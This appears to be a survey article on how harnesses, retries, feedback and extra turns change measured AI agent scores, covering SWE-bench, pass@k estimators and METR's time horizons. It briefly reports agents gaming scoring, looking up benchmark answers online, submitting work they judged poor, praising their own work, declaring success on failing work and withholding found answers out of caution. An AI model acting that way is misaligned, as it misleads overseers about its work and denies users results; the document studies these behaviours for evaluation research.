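# Multi-turn scaffolding and single-run evaluation: how retries, feedback and further turns change the measured performance of AI agents on long tasks

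## Runs, turns, attempts and feedback: the terms and the arithmetic

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command or calls another tool, reads the result and acts again, until it stops or reaches a limit. Evaluators measure agents by setting them tasks with a checkable outcome, such as repairing a fault in a program, and counting how many they complete. The count depends on the model and on the rules of the test, which set how long the agent may work, how many answers it may submit, what feedback it gets after a wrong answer, and whether a user sends it further messages during the task. On long tasks, the same model can get quite different scores under different rules.

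### One task from prompt to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of coding agents, has very simple rules. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task began as an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, which a developer later resolved. The model gets the issue's text and the project's complete code, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change.

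One task comes from requests, a library that Python programs use to fetch web pages. When a program gave the type of request as raw bytes, which Python writes as b'GET', the library sent the letter b and the quotation marks to the server too, and the server returned "404 Not Found". *SWE-agent* (2024) follows an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo through this task. The opening prompt described a command line, listed the available commands and required exactly one command per reply. The issue text came next, along with some tips, and the first tip was to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The agent found the right file, searched it for the faulty conversion, and edited the code to decode bytes into text first. It then wrote a short script that sent a request with its type in bytes, ran it and got "200 OK". It deleted the script and entered the submit command.

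The benchmark's own tests ran only after that. A SWE-bench patch has to apply without error and pass every test attached to the task. At least one of those tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 more check that existing functionality still works. The agent's patch passed them all, so it counted as a success even though the developer had solved the problem with a different function.

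A run is everything from the opening prompt to the submit command. A step is one model call and the command that follows it. The harness, also called the scaffold, is the program around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools, carries out each command, returns the output and applies the stopping rules. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that a harness can lose information in both directions. An edit may be meant to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the harness replaces every match. Or the harness may shorten a long output and drop the test failure that the model needed. A score therefore reflects the model and the harness together.

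In the harness that *SWE-agent* introduced, a run could also end after three malformed replies in a row or at a cost limit, where the harness submitted any existing edits. With GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark, 266 of the 1,589 runs that ended with the submit command solved their task, compared with 20 of the 630 that hit the cost limit with edits in hand. Some of that gap must arise because harder tasks take longer. Still, a failure at the limit is weaker evidence of inability than a wrong answer the agent chose to submit.

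The test of the requests agent was a single-run evaluation, with one request, one run, one scored submission and no outside feedback. The agent did get feedback from its own script, and could have gone back to the code if the script had returned another 404. A single run can therefore include a lot of trial and error, but the evaluator doesn't tell the agent whether its answer is right.

### Three meanings of "turn"

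Papers on agents use "turn" for at least three things. Often it means a step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of "turns" in a run, where a turn is one action and the observation that comes back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise describes agents that call tools "over many turns". In this sense, repairing requests was a multi-turn task, although the user sent only one message.

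*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) uses "turn" in another sense. Each of its multi-turn coding tasks is a series of instructions, and the agent keeps editing the workspace left by its earlier work. This kind of turn, a user turn, consists of one message from a user, a simulated user or the evaluator, plus all the steps the agent takes before it hands back control.

A turn can also mean one more answer submitted for scoring, and confusing this with a step has caused an error in working code. Inspect Evals corrected the error on 1 May 2026, according to the change log for its *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must find a secret string, or "flag". Each exercise had a max_turns setting meant to limit the agent's steps, but the software passed that number to the harness as a limit on submissions. A cap of twenty steps, for example, would have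 allowed the agent twenty guesses at the flag.

"Attempt" is also ambiguous. Anthropic defines a trial as one attempt at a task, so an attempt is a whole run. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, describes a harness in which an attempt is a submission within a run. It is less ambiguous to call a further submission in the same run, with earlier work kept, a "retry" and a fresh start a "new run".

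### Six departures from the single run

A protocol is the full set of rules for a test. It can differ from the single run in six basic ways, and many protocols combine several.

| Change | What the agent receives | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | More text, time or memory in the same run | Time |
| Retry without feedback | Permission to replace its answer, with no word on whether it was right | Time and an occasion to reconsider |
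| Retry with correctness feedback | "Right" or "wrong" after each submission | Selection |
| Retry with diagnostic feedback | An account of what was wrong | Selection and information |
| New runs | The original task again, with nothing kept | A fresh start, and selection if someone can pick out the success |
| New information from a user | Further requirements or corrections in later messages | Information that belongs to the task |

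Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, also limits the memory and time for each task. Gupta and colleagues found that removing those limits raised success by roughly 5–10% across models. Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between its most and least generous set-ups on the same benchmark, and concluded that agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

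Retries with and without feedback are easy to confuse, but McFadyen and colleagues tested them separately. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with the same harness and token budgets in both conditions. Without feedback, the model saw only "Your answer has been saved" after each submission. It could continue until it ran out of tokens or a separate model judged three consecutive answers to be equivalent. With correctness feedback, which they call oracle feedback, the model learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. (On one medical benchmark, it learned a partial score.) Being told only that an answer is wrong doesn't help the agent find the error, but it no longer has to judge its own work. An agent that stops too early has to try again, and one that has found the answer can't go on to replace it with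 a wrong one. The gains from this feedback varied by benchmark.

In Inspect, one setting controls how many times the agent may submit an answer, and the default is once. If the evaluator sets the number of attempts to three, the software scores each submission and lets the agent continue after a wrong one. The evaluator can also replace the standard wrong-answer message with a custom one, which may turn correctness feedback into diagnostic feedback even though the number of attempts stays the same. A report that gives only the number of attempts therefore leaves out what the agent was told after a wrong answer.

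Diagnostic feedback gives the agent information it might never have found. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) compares agents that get one submission and no diagnosis with agents that get a second submission if the first fails, along with feedback drawn from the marking scheme. This comparison changes both the number of chances and the feedback, so on its own it cannot show which of them helped. A third condition, in which the agent is told only that its first submission was wrong before it tries again, would separate the two effects. *GameAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of game-development tasks, allows up to five submissions on most tasks and gives task-specific feedback after each. It scores the files that remain at the end, so an agent that reaches a good version and then spoils it loses the credit. If the benchmark counted the best submission instead, the agent would keep that credit, but the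 evaluator would be selecting among its attempts, even if the agent received no feedback.

When a user reveals the task bit by bit, the right comparison is with an agent that had the full instructions from the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) makes this comparison possible by keeping the original tests. Its user simulator, a language model playing the user, opens with incomplete instructions, then inspects the agent's files, criticises them and provides the remaining requirements as the work goes on. By the end, the agent has received all the instructions it would have had at the start of an ordinary single run, but it has built part of the program before knowing all the requirements. Extra user turns can therefore lower a score even though extra submissions can raise it.

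Choosing among these options is part of elicitation, in which an evaluator uses prompts, tools, budget and retries to bring out what a model can do. An evaluator cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model or the elicitation was weak. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

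Models generate text partly at random, so an agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Three measures describe this variation: pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Evaluators compute each measure per task, then average across tasks.

Measuring pass@5 by making exactly five runs per task and checking for a success gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generated 200 programs per task and calculated from those. If n runs contain c successes, the estimate for a task is

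pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. Take ten runs with three successes. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 21 of them consist wholly of failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. As a function of p the curve bends downwards, so chance errors in the observed rate pull the average estimate below the true value. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who proposed the measure for customer-service agents, where one success in eight is of little use.

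Average pass@1 does not determine either measure, because both also depend on how difficulty varies across tasks. If every task in a benchmark has a success chance of 0.3, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. If instead half the tasks have a chance of 0.6 and the other half have a chance of zero, average pass@1 is still 0.3, but pass@5 is only about 0.49, and pass@k cannot exceed 0.5 however many runs are added.

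Real tasks vary at least this much. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 0.36. If Codex had a 0.36 chance of solving each problem, its average pass@5 would be 0.89. With the actual probabilities, it is 0.54.

For pass^k the effect is the opposite. In *τ-bench*, an agent using GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the agent must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done poorly on others. Anthropic's guide describes pass@k as approaching 100% and pass^k as falling to zero by the tenth run. This is about right for a single task with a middling success rate, but not for a benchmark average. The guide also warns that when one of the strongest models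 fails a task in all of a hundred runs, the task itself is most often broken.

Recent agents still show large gaps between the two measures, and their ranking depends on whether the buyer needs one success or twenty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) reports twenty runs on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the best result of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, at 58.31%, but second on pass^20, at 46.89%, so it was very consistent on the tasks it could do.

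Turning a high pass@k into a correct submission also requires a way to recognise which sample is correct. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of choosing the best of k samples with an "oracle" that knows the tests. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose from 100 samples. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on selecting with the tests. The problems asked for single functions and the model dates from 2021. Later models may be better at judging their own work, but producing a correct answer among many samples is still different from submitting it.

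Reported figures are sometimes mislabeled. The original 3CB protocol counts an exercise as solved if any of ten runs finds the flag, which is pass@10. Inspect averages repeated runs by default, which gives pass@1, and evaluators have to change a second setting to reproduce the original rule.

The formulas assume that every run starts from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier runs must not affect later ones. A database that isn't reset between runs violates this condition, as does an agent that remembers earlier runs. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, estimates pass^k from three independent sessions per task and separately tests an agent whose memory persists across sessions. The memory agent's success in a third session is evidence about learning, so including it in the pass^k formula would mix learning with reliability across independent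 runs.

Runs and steps are also separate quantities. Zhu and colleagues use Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K runs succeeds when each run may take at most T steps. Raising K adds runs that start from scratch, while raising T gives each run more steps to find and fix its mistakes.

### Fifty steps in a row

An artificial example shows the value of that room. Suppose a task takes fifty steps, the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all fifty succeed is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

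If the agent gets two new runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.64^2, or about 60%. This is pass@2, and it is useful only if somebody can tell which run worked. A user who picks one of the two at random still has a 36% chance of getting a successful run.

If the agent has only one run but can redo each failed step once, a step fails only if it goes wrong twice, which has a chance of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. All fifty steps then succeed with a chance of 0.9996^50, or about 98%. The agent repeats one step on average, whereas a second run would repeat all fifty. Reaching 98% by new runs alone would take nine runs, because each new run discards the steps that succeeded along with the one that failed.

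Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic round and ask how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen level s. With a constant success chance p per step and no correction of errors, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds of success, H is about 34 steps at p = 0.98 and 69 at p = 0.99. One retry per error raises an initial p of 0.98 to an effective 0.9996, and H to more than 1,700. Small changes in the reliability of each step produce large changes in the length of task an agent can finish, and the retry cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.04%.

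The example assumes that errors are independent, that the agent or somebody else detects them at once, and that the agent can undo them. All three assumptions fail in real tasks, though to different degrees.

Sinha and colleagues tested independence directly by having models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, one number per message. For models that answered without reasoning first, accuracy fell as the conversation went on, partly because of the earlier errors themselves. When the researchers rewrote the earlier part of the conversation to contain more wrong answers, the models made more mistakes at the hundredth message. Larger models still showed this effect. Models that reason before answering did not, so it may matter less for current agents, but even a reasoning agent can misread something at the third step and base the next forty on it. Recovering from an error can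 be hard. Zhu and colleagues inserted an error into runs by Qwen3-4B, a small model, and let it continue. It went on to succeed in 22.9% of cases on a coding benchmark and 38.6% in a grid-navigation game. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on whether whole runs succeed, raised these figures to 38.5% and 51.3%.

Long tasks probably differ most from the example in how often the agent notices its errors. If it notices only half of them, the 98% drops to 60%, no better than two new runs. Unnoticed errors are common enough that *FINCOSMOS* measures them separately with a "silent failure rate", the share of sessions that close with the status "satisfied" although the work fails a mandatory check. Outside feedback helps most when the agent wrongly believes it has finished. When the environment already exposes a mistake, as the 404 response did in the requests task, the agent can correct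 itself within a single run, and the evaluator's "wrong" adds little. A verdict at the end of the run is still much weaker than the one in the example, which comes straight after the faulty step, because the agent learns only that something in fifty steps is wrong and has to find out what.

Whether an agent can undo an error depends on the task. In a coding test, the agent can usually change the file again. In the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, the agent can modify or cancel a pending order only once, and a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once, so an agent that exchanges the wrong item fails even if it notices the mistake immediately. For such tasks, the 36% is the more relevant figure, and extra retries do little to improve it.

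### The time horizon

Counting steps works for artificial tasks, but real tasks have no fixed number of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures length in human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. They fit the following curve to its results:

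chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time skilled people took on a task, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR made about eight runs per agent and task, scored each as a success or a failure, and fitted the curve to the success rates, so the horizon is based on pass@1.

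## One request, one run: METR's time horizon and changes of harness

METR's time horizon is among the most widely cited measures of AI progress, and it is based on single runs. The agent gets one set of instructions and works alone, and METR scores what it submits. If the same model could finish much longer tasks with a better harness, METR's figures would understate what current models can do.

### How METR measures a horizon

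The tasks come from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and from a set of shorter software tasks. They are self-contained, and software can check the result. To time each task, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by a few very slow attempts than an ordinary mean. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead. Because the professionals start without background knowledge of the task, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

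METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its regular measurements, describes how METR tests a new model. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a harness and fixes faults unrelated to ability. It then makes six runs per task on a larger, separate set, about a thousand runs in all. In each run the agent takes as many steps as it needs, up to a token limit and a time limit. Afterwards METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens, and reviewers re-score runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the task. METR often has to restart runs because the test software has broken down, but these restarts are new runs rather than retries.

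The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An evaluator also cannot create a long task by stringing short ones together, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

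A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to how a model will do on any single task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of them, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so new runs could help only with the mixed third. GPT-5 would therefore solve about 67% of these tasks if one successful run were enough, and about 33% if every run had to succeed.

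### From minutes to a work week

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved the tests from Vivaria, METR's own software, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, which separates the effect of changing the software from the effect of changing the tasks. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes.

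| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in one system than in the other. Both did better under Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but the difference in its scores was not significant, which shows how noisy the estimates are. On the new tasks, o3's horizons were almost the same in both systems, at 116 and 119 minutes. Changing the tasks had larger effects. Between the two versions, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and one GPT-4 model's fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to chance.

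Equal ratios between horizons don't always mean equal differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis showed that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's drop from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes is within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably reflects a small loss of ability.

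METR ran short of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the suite nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The following month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

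The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating the human times as estimates instead of exact values widens the confidence intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon figure, provided METR did not give the harder tasks to more skilled people. The reanalysis could not test for this possible bias.

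METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

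The update also includes more open-ended work, where the models did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The single run probably makes this worse, because an agent can run its code to find faults but has no equivalent way to test an evaluation it has designed. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June on an open-ended research task, when it made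 poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

The work-week figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable results that an agent does unattended, in a harness that METR chose. METR treats the horizons in its original paper as lower bounds, partly because the team spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others.

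### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

METR takes most of its measurements with two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics object that commercial coding products should do better, given how much work has gone into them. In February 2026 METR tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Harness | How it works | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats | Claude Opus 4.5 |
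| Claude Code | A similar loop, but the agent can start subagents to search the code or plan | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Triframe | Before every action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions and several raters compare them; only the highest-rated action goes ahead | GPT-5 |
| Codex | A simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files | GPT-5 |

Both products also have much more elaborate prompts, which tell the agent to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Their makers have tuned them for their own models, whereas METR's harnesses are general-purpose. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was compared with the METR harness that appeared stronger for its model.

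METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly resampled the tasks and runs with replacement, recalculated both horizons each time and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. If anything, GPT-5 did worse in OpenAI's own product, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements either.

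Too few tokens could have hidden an advantage of one harness over another. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever harness they used. METR plotted the score each agent would have had at lower limits, and the curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million. METR therefore repeated the Claude Code measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

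A better clue comes from the run records, in which GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a short report and an offer such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and often check on the work, whereas its tasks allow no human input. A user could accept the offer or point out a mistake, but in a single run the agent has no further chance to improve its answer after the report. A product designed around such exchanges may lose much of its advantage when no one replies.

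Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had different problems. In one run it made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

METR lists other reasons for caution. It had to adapt both products to run inside Inspect, and it thinks small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. It also ran Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for the product. The METR researcher who ran the comparison doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon, but the effect could still be considerable.

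### Larger differences on other benchmarks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) found much larger gaps between harnesses. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts. Starace ran five models (Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the middle level, three times each. His script repeated runs that crashed but never runs that ended in a wrong answer, so each attempt allowed only one submission.

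Each model worked in three harnesses. The first was a standard ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the rater reviewed progress and either asked for revisions or declared the task complete. The third had the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Starace had registered four predictions in advance:

- **The harness would move accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for at least one model on the easier questions.** This held. The gap between the best and worst harness was 23 points for Haiku.
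- **The strongest models would depend less on the harness.** They did not do so consistently. On the harder questions the gap was 28 points for Opus, 22 for Sonnet, 17 for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5, after Starace set aside runs affected by a software fault.
- **The planner, actor and rater would beat ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones.** On the harder questions they did so for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5.
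- **Planning first would help with questions that involve reading files.** It didn't.

Opus's 28-point gap falls to 14 points if runs stopped by the software fault count as failures. The fault mainly affected the two more structured harnesses, which had been doing better, so leaving those runs out widens the gap. The harnesses also had different tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. On the harder questions, the clear differences for Opus and Sonnet were between ReAct and the other two, so some of the gain may have come from the tools.

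The evidence is cleaner for Haiku on the easier questions, where the plan-first harness scored clearly differently from the planner, actor and rater harness, although both had the same tools. The way a harness organises the work can therefore matter on its own, at least for a smaller model. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off to save money. A separate planning stage may partly replace the model's own reasoning, so the gaps between harnesses could be smaller in normal use.

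Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared agents on a larger scale than Starace did, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. The models included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the benchmarks covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Direct comparisons had been scarce, with four or more of the models tested in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. The team used task-specific harnesses for most benchmarks and added a general-purpose one for three of them.

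The records of these runs show how a harness can distort a score. One harness for *τ-bench*'s airline tasks leaked data to the agent. An automated search of the logs uncovered the leak after the researchers had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, the prompt told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. A single-run evaluation counts this as a failure. Some agents looked up the benchmark's answers online, which would distort a score by raising it. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs, so a harness that makes a model think longer won't necessarily improve the result.

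### Making an agent keep working

METR's comparison changed how an agent chooses its actions but let it decide when it had finished. Experiments from June 2026 intervened in the decision to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would lead a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to produce poems that a judge liked. The judge was another copy of Opus 4.6 with hidden preferences. During the run, the agent could request scores, or "labels", for sample poems up to a fixed budget. The experimenters then tested its final prompt on new poems.

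The researchers divided performance into efficiency (how much the agent improves with each label) and propensity (how many labels it uses before it stops). Given a larger budget, the agent used more labels but a much smaller share of those available. It therefore left much of a large budget unused, however efficient it was.

Prompts mainly changed how efficiently the agent used labels. The researchers told it that the task could be learned and that near-perfect scores were possible, and advised it to look for quite different ideas and run controlled comparisons. Scores rose although the agent bought no more labels. With a budget of 10,000 labels, it read and wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens. For GPT-5.5, the sentence about near-perfect scores alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. Part of this gain came from the information in that sentence, since someone with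 a new problem often doesn't know whether a near-perfect solution exists.

Refusing to let the agent stop worked badly. In one version, the harness saved each submission and told the agent to work harder, which amounts to unlimited retries without correctness feedback. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent said it had run out of useful ideas or could not improve further, and it stopped requesting labels with more than half its budget left on average. In another version, the final test opened only after the agent had used 95% of its labels. The agent did so, but it used many of them on large batches of prompts it had already tested, just to reach the threshold.

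Clearing the agent's memory worked much better. In the "handoff" version, each submission ended the agent's work, and a fresh agent took over the same files with a summary from the previous one. Another version summarised the conversation every 40,000 tokens. These two reached the highest scores, and the handoff combined with the prompts roughly doubled performance at every budget. Both methods also raised scores at a budget of 1,000, where agents already used most of their labels, so the benefit didn't come only from using up unused labels. At that budget, the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens to think about roughly the same number of labels. Neither a manager agent that divided the budget among subagents nor a long instruction to try really hard helped.

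### One agent builds, another checks

In March 2026 Anthropic took a different approach, using a harness that builds whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a full specification. A builder then writes the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator opens the running program in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agree in writing on what counts as finished. If the work falls below the threshold on any criterion, the stage fails and the builder gets a detailed account of the faults. The builder is therefore retrying with diagnostic feedback, but the whole process is still a single run, because the feedback comes from another copy of the model and no person or hidden test is involved.

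A separate evaluator is used because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In early runs the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults, but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer read its logs and adjusted its instructions wherever its judgement differed from his own. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable.

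In the main trial, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once in the full harness. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the games didn't work because the characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a more polished program with a playable game, although a wall that the character could not jump over blocked part of the level. Nextpoint's *Article Review* gives the costs as $9 for the single agent and $200 for the harness.

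The difference in quality was obvious, but the trial cannot show what caused it. The harness spent over twenty times as much, and its planner expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, so the builder worked from a different brief than the single agent. About 22 new runs of the single agent would have cost $200. One of them might have produced a playable game, and the evaluator could have been used to find it. Each setup was also run only once, and the engineer who designed the harness judged the results.

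Anthropic's later changes show more about which parts mattered. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the separate stages and had the evaluator check the program only at the end of a round of building. The new model built a music-production program in about four hours for $124, and the builder worked coherently for more than two of those hours without the stages that Opus 4.5 had needed. The evaluator still found important gaps. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't capture sound. But Anthropic found that the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on work that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably alone.

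### Whether the findings conflict

Anthropic saw a large gain and METR saw none, although both used the same model, Opus 4.5. The difference is partly due to what each harness added. Claude Code gave the agent a to-do list and subagents for searching and planning, but no independent evaluator that could reject finished work and no fresh agent to take over when the first tried to stop. METR's result is good evidence that better prompts and tools around a simple loop make little difference to these models on its tasks, but it is weak evidence about harnesses that change who decides when the work is done.

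The effect sizes are also easier to reconcile than they look, because the logistic curve behind METR's horizons can convert Starace's percentage points into changes in horizon. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become five times longer. A harness that raises success from 50% to 60% on tasks at the horizon, and shifts the rest of the curve to match, then lengthens the horizon by about 60%. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 in January was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so METR could well miss an improvement of that size, even though running both harnesses on the same tasks removes some of the noise. A rise of 28 points, from 50% to 78%, would make the horizon more than four times as long, which METR would probably have noticed.

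Starace's measure also tends to make differences look larger, because it takes the gap between the best and worst of three harnesses. That gap can never be negative, and chance alone will usually make it positive. METR set a harder test by comparing each product with a harness it already knew to suit the model.

The type of task probably matters most. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, a far larger gap than any of these harness comparisons found. An agent that can easily check its own progress can keep correcting itself in a plain loop. Software can score the final answers on METR's tasks, but the agent doesn't necessarily have access to that scoring while it works.

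An evaluator agent seems most useful when a check is possible but the builder doesn't do it properly. The broken game is a clear example, since anyone who tried to play it would have found the fault within seconds. An evaluator built on the same model helps less when the check needs good judgement. Anthropic's evaluator could not hear the music it was meant to assess, and METR's researchers found no use for the evaluations that models designed in November. The poem experiments differ from these cases because the judge's scores were available throughout, but the agent stopped asking for them too soon.

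None of these experiments ran METR's long tasks with and without an independent evaluator using the same number of tokens. The February result supports METR's choice of harness over the commercial products of that time, but without that comparison it doesn't show that METR's horizons are close to the longest the models could achieve unattended.

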